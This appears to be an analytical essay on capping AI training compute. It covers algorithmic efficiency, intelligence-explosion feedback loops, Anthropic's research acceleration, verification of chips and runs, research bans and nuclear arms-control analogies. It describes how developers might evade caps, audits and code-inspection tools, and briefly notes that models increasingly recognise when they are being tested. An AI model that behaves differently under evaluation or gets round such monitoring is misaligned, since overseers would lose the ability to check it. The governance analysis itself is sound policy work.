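score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models had scores on several benchmarks, so the researchers could fit 179 models and 38 benchmarks onto one scale. They could then compare how much training compute models from different dates needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues admit that treating capability as a single number is a simplification. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training improvements that a text-prediction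 test would mostly miss, which may explain part of the difference between the two rates.

To find how long a hundredfold fall takes, divide the logarithm of 100 by the logarithm of the yearly factor. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would then fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after these times:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
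| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 8.5 years |
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About threefold | 4.2 years |
| Combined benchmarks | About sixfold | 2.6 years |

The wait depends less on the starting point than on the rate of improvement. If the model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the wait would be a year longer at threefold a year and about seven months longer at sixfold.

Researchers measured both language-model rates when developers could make their runs as large as they could afford. A cap might slow progress, because some methods may be hard to discover or perfect without large runs. AI systems that do research might speed progress up. The table shows what would happen if a cap had no effect on research, so it is useful as a baseline but should not be read as a forecast.

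### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, which shows how far algorithms had already reduced the computation one leading company needed. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training computation had usually been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some models used far less than 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If a frontier model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an equally capable model would fit under a 10²⁴ cap after 3.1 years if algorithmic progress cut the required computation threefold each year, or after 1.9 years if it cut it sixfold.

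In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's rated speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the spending pays for serving customers, but a government that monitored only the size of Anthropic's runs would still have seen little of what the company was doing with its chips.

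McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about regulation, saying that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic supported California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point but has argued since June for 10²⁵, a change that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. In the online discussion that backslashN started, commenters worried about secret projects. Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs fewer chips than people thought, small hidden clusters become dangerous sooner, and a pause could not last as long.

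Nesov's reply in the same discussion makes the disclosure look less alarming. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods found since then would cut this to about 10²⁶, which is still a hundred times MIRI's cap.

### Can software progress feed itself on fixed hardware?

Researchers at Forethought, including Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, have made the best-known case that it can. Once AI systems do the research, an algorithm that halves the computation a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers then look for the next improvement. The process speeds up only if improvements do not become too hard to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this:

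r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles effort again, so progress accelerates without new chips. If r is below 1, progress slows. A 2025 Forethought paper put r at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Small differences in the data can determine whether r is above or below 1. If research inputs grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has been, the two published rates of efficiency progress, threefold and sixfold a year, would give an r of about 0.8 (log 3 ÷ log 4) and 1.3 respectively.

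#### How far can labour replace computation?

The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that includes both inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Here, doubling the labour on the same chips speeds up progress by only about 46%. The feedback loop is also weaker. If AI labour grows in step with algorithmic efficiency while the chips stay fixed, r must exceed about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55) for progress to accelerate.

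This formula still lets labour make up for any shortage of chips, given enough of it. Many economists would expect a harder limit. They describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the curve above). If σ is below 1 and the two inputs start out equally important, then even unlimited labour can speed up research by at most

2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

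Research could go at most twice as fast if σ is 0.5, about five times as fast if it is 0.7, and about 500 times as fast if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or above, there is no limit.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they used total research computation, σ came out well above 1, so labour could replace chips. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead. On that assumption σ came out close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Four companies over ten years do not provide enough data to choose between these models, which differ in how large they assume an experiment has to be to be informative about frontier systems.

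Defenders of the Forethought view reply that researchers have often extrapolated from small experiments. They add that as algorithms improve, an experiment that reaches a given level of ability needs less compute, so a fixed stock of chips supports more of them. AI researchers may also choose experiments better and stop failing ones earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn define their measure so that doubling a researcher's skill at choosing experiments has the same effect as doubling chip speed. When they put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better choice of experiments alone could drive runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that results from 40-hour tasks carry over to frontier research and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

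#### Do new algorithms work at small scale?

Some innovations help much more in large runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new network design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If developers discovered it while their runs were small and then made them much larger, anyone who later estimated the gain would credit the algorithm with an improvement that came partly from the extra computation.

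In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people had assumed. The 2024 estimate by Ho's group implied that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run.

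Jack Sanderson and colleagues reached a related result the same year with small language models. Combined, the improvements that work at any scale cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others, which help mainly in large runs, made the smallest models worse.

Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months instead of every decade. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the true gain is 2.5-fold. These numbers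 are also invented, and Davidson wants companies to publish real ones. Until they do, his claim that the correction is small rests on a guess about how often they measure their progress.

A per-run cap would create the same conditions that Davidson describes, since developers could never give a new algorithm a larger run than the old one had. Methods that help only above the cap would be of little use to a developer who obeyed it. But researchers can sometimes identify such methods using smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale by training both designs at several small sizes and comparing the slopes of their scaling curves. A developer could do the same under a cap, and would then know which methods to use if the cap were lifted or if it decided to cheat.

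#### Anthropic as a test case

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to observing these effects from outside. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

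*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the study to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If capability grows twice as fast and training computation does not, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times. On this reading, progress doubled even though the shortage of chips had already cancelled out most of the benefit of AI labour.

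Tadepalli thinks more of the acceleration came from computation. A company whose researchers have many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than 50% of the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused any of it. OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, around the time the company introduced models that reason at length, but AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and may have been the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning.

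### What the dispute means for each kind of limit

On the Forethought view, a per-run cap would leave the feedback loop largely intact, because AI researchers could still run thousands of small experiments. Each improvement would let developers get more from a run of the permitted size. The cap would delay dangerous models until algorithms improved enough to produce them within it, which could take much less than the 2.6 to 4.2 years in the table if AI research sped up.

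The opposite view, that an experiment has to be close to frontier size to be useful, supports a per-run cap only in part. If it is right, a low cap would block experiments relevant to the frontier, but it would also stop the largest legal run from growing. A company that kept adding chips could then run more and more experiments at that size, which would ease the shortage that Whitfill and Wu describe for anyone trying to improve models just below the cap.

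The historical record suggests that many innovations could still be made under even a strict cap. Peter Barnett, a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation their developers had used. About half would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. This count treats all innovations equally, though one as important as the transformer may be worth more than a dozen minor improvements. The computation used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations has also doubled each year. Still, Barnett's figures help to explain why MIRI's drafters wanted to ban some research as well as large runs.

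An aggregate compute limit would do more under either view, because it would restrict the number of experiments as well as their size. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a tenfold cut in research computation slows progress to about 35% of its former rate if labour stays the same. A laboratory could make up for this with about 6.6 times as much labour. AI researchers might supply that labour, but they run on chips too. If AI did all the research and an aggregate limit cut the chips for both AI labour and experiments tenfold, progress would also slow tenfold. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict research computation.

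If Forethought is right, freezing the number of chips would not be enough, because its argument already assumes that hardware stays fixed. A limit would have to reduce the number of chips companies already hold or keep them from using most of those chips for research. Chips are at least easier to check than ideas, and Anthropic describes computation as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

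A blunt limit would also affect safety research. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute and AI-led research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit only the share of compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could evade the basic version by mislabelling its work. With stricter auditing, they think the error could stay at around 6% even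 if companies tried hard to cheat.

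## Where does the nuclear comparison hold, and where does it fail?

The nuclear record is most useful for predicting how researchers respond to a ceiling. After March 1976, American designers kept their tests to about 150 kilotons and continued to develop warheads. A per-run cap would give AI developers the same reason to concentrate on work the cap allows, and they could do it far more cheaply. An underground test cost $10 million to $70 million, while 40 hours on one H100, enough for a small experiment, costs about $80 at $2 an hour.

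Researchers in both fields also use small trials to learn about large systems, but forecasts in AI are probably less reliable. Weapons simulations start from measured properties of materials, whereas a scaling law is only a curve fitted to past results. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites engineers who say many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly.

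Work done before a limit keeps its value in both cases, and more so in AI. The United States kept its test data, but AI developers could also keep using the models they had trained, so they would have a strong reason to finish their largest runs before a cap took effect, as weapons laboratories did before the 1976 deadline. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored.

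Limits on numbers also don't capture improvements in the items counted. New START counted a W76 warhead as one both before and after it received a better fuze. Negotiators can account for faster chips by counting in H100-equivalents, but they have no agreed unit that accounts for better algorithms.

### A test leaves data, a training run leaves a model

A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves measurements. A government still needs years to manufacture warheads using those measurements and load the warheads onto missiles. A training run leaves a finished model that its developer can use the same day, so late detection is much less useful. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied learn about the violation but get no warning beforehand. However, a large training run lasts for weeks or months,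 so inspectors could stop it partway, which they could not do with a nuclear explosion that is over in less than a second.

Copying a model is easy. According to Barnett, the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Copying one would take a little over five minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed MIRI's draft uses to define a cluster. Developers also make many copies during training, because they spread the model across many chips and regularly save it. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Under START, by contrast, each side could destroy a silo or a bomber in the open, where the other side's satellites could see the wreckage.

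Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained instead of trying to control them afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. This is a stronger reason to limit single events than any behind the 1974 treaty. Soviet designers would have learned only a little more about warheads from one forbidden test, but a single forbidden training run could produce a dangerous model that nobody could take back. A cap on training could therefore achieve more than the cap on yield did, but it has to work almost every time.

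A FLOP also differs from a kiloton because better algorithms let developers get more capability from it each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. At the highest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today could be reached under a cap of 10²⁴ in just over a year. By contrast, a primary of about 10 kilotons can ignite a large secondary today, just as it could in 1974. A kiloton did become more useful to military planners as missiles grew more accurate, but better guidance did not help designers learn more from a 150-kiloton test.

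Nuclear weapons research also never automated itself. Computers calculated implosions, but a finished warhead did not help design the next one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, interprets their letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating this research. Automation would also remove a constraint that slowed nuclear work. The skills needed to conduct nuclear tests faded after testing stopped because the people who had them retired, whereas a model that can do AI research keeps its skills as long as someone keeps the file.

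### Limiting chips also limits research

START's limits on warheads did not slow the weapons laboratories, because designers did not need deployed warheads for their research. AI researchers, however, need chips, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how a company uses the same stock of chips to serve customers, improve its models and do safety research. An aggregate compute limit would therefore restrict research much more directly than START did. It would also cost more, because companies earn money from those chips, while warheads earned no revenue.

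Gan also shows what could go wrong if an agreement stopped research but let the number of chips grow. In this economic model, two countries pause AI development, one six months behind the other. If the lagging country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so if the lagging country cheated two years into the pause, it would catch up in only 5.7 months.

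With less time to respond, each country needs more monitoring to deter the other from cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

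Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates. The mechanism is plausible without them and is a good argument for the optional limit on chip production in MIRI's draft. Stored warheads gave the United States and Russia a similar ability to break out of New START, but those reserves were not doubling every six months.

### What inspectors would learn

Distant seismographs can record a nuclear test without the tester's help, but a data centre's power use shows only that it is busy, not what it is computing. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let monitors check it. This would warn each side of the other's large runs without capping them.

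To check the size of a training run, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them and what the run involves. The same information could also show them how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a company organises its most valuable process.

Daley places AI clusters between missile silos and biological facilities. A silo is large and fixed and has one purpose, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big AI cluster is nearly as conspicuous as a silo but has as many uses as a fermenter.

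New START dealt with a simpler version of this problem by letting crews cover their warheads. Daley wants AI monitoring to protect secrets similarly, a property he calls filterability. Monitors would receive proof that a run complied with the rules, and the inspected country could check what else they had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, but no one yet knows whether they could do so across a whole agreement, against a determined state.

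Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even summary reports, collected over months, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use to work out when a new model was due. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from the data it shares today. It may therefore offer less access when monitoring improves.

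It is hard to settle how much verification is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number reflected how much doubt the government was willing to accept and did not come from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

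Opponents of a complete ban later pointed to decoupling, the muffling of a test in a large cavity. The technique was real, but they tended to assume the conditions that made it easiest. Daley expects compute thresholds to raise similar arguments over how large a secret run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Science can narrow the range of answers, but politicians have to choose among them.

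Daley worries that these problems will make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments take firm positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

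Plan A's supporters are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement that should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and put them in data centres that both could audit. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

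These figures ease the worry about finding chips more than they ease Daley's worry about secrets. Barnett also warns that the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1% would be 200,000. Someone who gathered them in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days at the speeds MIRI's drafters assume. But many of those chips would be scattered across small sites, which would make such a run much harder.

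### Restricting research beneath the cap

The most controversial measure MIRI's drafters propose for research beneath the cap is a ban on some of it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Officials would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

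The drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private company. The comparison is loose because the Act controlled who could know about weapons research, while the government's own laboratories went on doing it. The secrecy rule's legal basis is also uncertain. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates free speech.

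The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer counterpart because it banned the development of certain missile defences, including those based at sea or in space. But the American negotiators explained that "development" began only with field testing, partly because satellites could not see inside laboratories. AI research has no equivalent of a field test, so inspectors would have to enter the laboratories.

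In 1946 the United States proposed going further than yield thresholds or warhead limits, with an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities, including research on atomic explosives. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people now propose a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* predicts that such proposals will meet some of the same obstacles, although joint research on AI safety might succeed even if they fail.

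#### Can anyone define and enforce a research ban?

A ban needs a definition of general-purpose research, which is hard to write. An engineer who finds a faster way to train a medical model may have found a faster way to train any model. Better training data can also make a model more capable, and it is unclear which data improvements a ban should cover. The drafters leave the boundary to officials, who could change it as the technology changed. Scher, one of the draft's four authors, sets the question aside in the paper on verification.

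Enforcement is difficult because much of the research needs few chips. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue took fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and MIRI's draft would not require anyone to declare clusters that small. Scher still lists 28 ways to check compliance, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects. The US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, is a possible model.

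Inspectors could also check training runs on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A researcher might discover a new method on a few hidden chips but would usually need a large cluster to get the full benefit from it.

A ban could greatly slow research even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level because most researchers and investors obey the law. Suppose it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion. The computation needed for a given capability, which had been falling threefold a year, would then fall by only about 10% a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap after about 42 years instead of about four.

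This estimate depends on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to interview and track. If AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Governments would at least face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

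Some of Scher's measures would intrude heavily on researchers by putting monitoring software on their computers or confining their work to secure rooms. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI's drafters acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think it smaller than the risk from a race to superintelligence, which could leave a handful of people in control of it. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

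Plan A, set out in the scenario *AI 2040*, would require AI research to be open instead of banning it, so that each country could see the other's discoveries. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post in favour of this approach, suggests that people could learn which research is frightening and stop doing it. A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make rules on large clusters useless. Openness would reassure rival governments, but anyone with hidden chips could also use the published research.

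#### A list of permitted methods

The approved list in MIRI's draft would cover network designs, ways of preparing data and reinforcement learning techniques. The nearest nuclear counterpart is SALT II's limit on new types of missile, which was also meant to restrict quality as well as numbers. The other side could estimate a missile's size from a distance, but a new training method could be harder to detect because it may be a few lines in a very large program.

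Scher suggests using AI tools to read the code and report only suspected violations, which would help protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure developers could not fool the tool or hide code from it. The list would not apply below 10²² FLOP, so it would do more to stop developers from using a new method at scale than from discovering it.

#### Lowering the thresholds

A cap has to fall as algorithms improve, so the current draft would let the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the decision to a council of 15 countries, which would vote by simple majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The veto probably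 makes the agreement easier for both powers to accept, but it also lets either one block a reduction.

The 150-kiloton ceiling had no procedure of this kind and never changed. START I lowered its warhead ceiling in stages, on dates fixed in advance. A compute cap could also follow a timetable. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold a year would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. But negotiators would have to guess how fast algorithms would improve, and a single advance like the transformer could put the timetable two years behind.

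The technical body could look for such advances by testing newly trained models. If models became more capable without using more computation, someone would probably have found a better method. This evidence would be indirect, like a seismologist's estimate of yield. Scher also notes that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

Lowering the cap also makes it harder for inspectors to find the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the size of the clusters they must monitor shrinks as fast as the computation needed for training. At a threefold reduction each year, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years. Barnett expects limits based on computation to become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model. The adjustable threshold therefore depends on the research ban and cannot replace it for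 long.

### The debate over nuclear analogies

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. They accept that both depend on scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. But a country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade material, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The AI industry is also mostly private. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

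They would rather limit what countries do with AI than try to contain the technology. One of their examples is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous naval manoeuvres but not ships.

Many of Klyman and Piliero's objections concern the spread of weapons to new countries, whereas the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and START restrained two governments that already had large arsenals. Klyman and Piliero also think preventing misuse is next to impossible once a powerful model exists, which is Barnett's main reason for restricting training. They even suggest that countries could notify each other before large training runs, an idea close to the agreement Daley considers.

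In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, questions the claim that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich explains that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disputes about where that line was. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, even when stronger ones were available. The origin of the 150-kiloton figure fits this pattern well and suggests that negotiators could agree on a definition of restricted AI research without a perfect technical boundary, though that definition might still leave out the research that matters most.

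Röhrlich also doubts that the shock of Hiroshima simply persuaded leaders to control nuclear weapons, since the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. The bombings had at least shown everyone what the weapons could do, whereas an agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to come before any such demonstration.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) considers the comparison useful if people choose the parallels carefully. Critics fear that it distracts governments from designing rules for what is new about AI. McNamara thinks governments can still learn from how rivals reduced risks through matching steps, and from the scientists who helped design nuclear safeguards. AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than those scientists did, so their advice is harder to treat as independent.

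Daley describes the analogy as "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn from nuclear history how to think about inspections and doubt, but that history does not show that the United States and China have a reason to limit AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had also largely finished developing their biggest warheads by 1974, and larger explosions were becoming less useful to them. AI developers still expect a great deal from more capable models. If one government believes that a lead in AI could give it a lasting monopoly, it has much less reason to accept a limit than Nixon and Brezhnev did.
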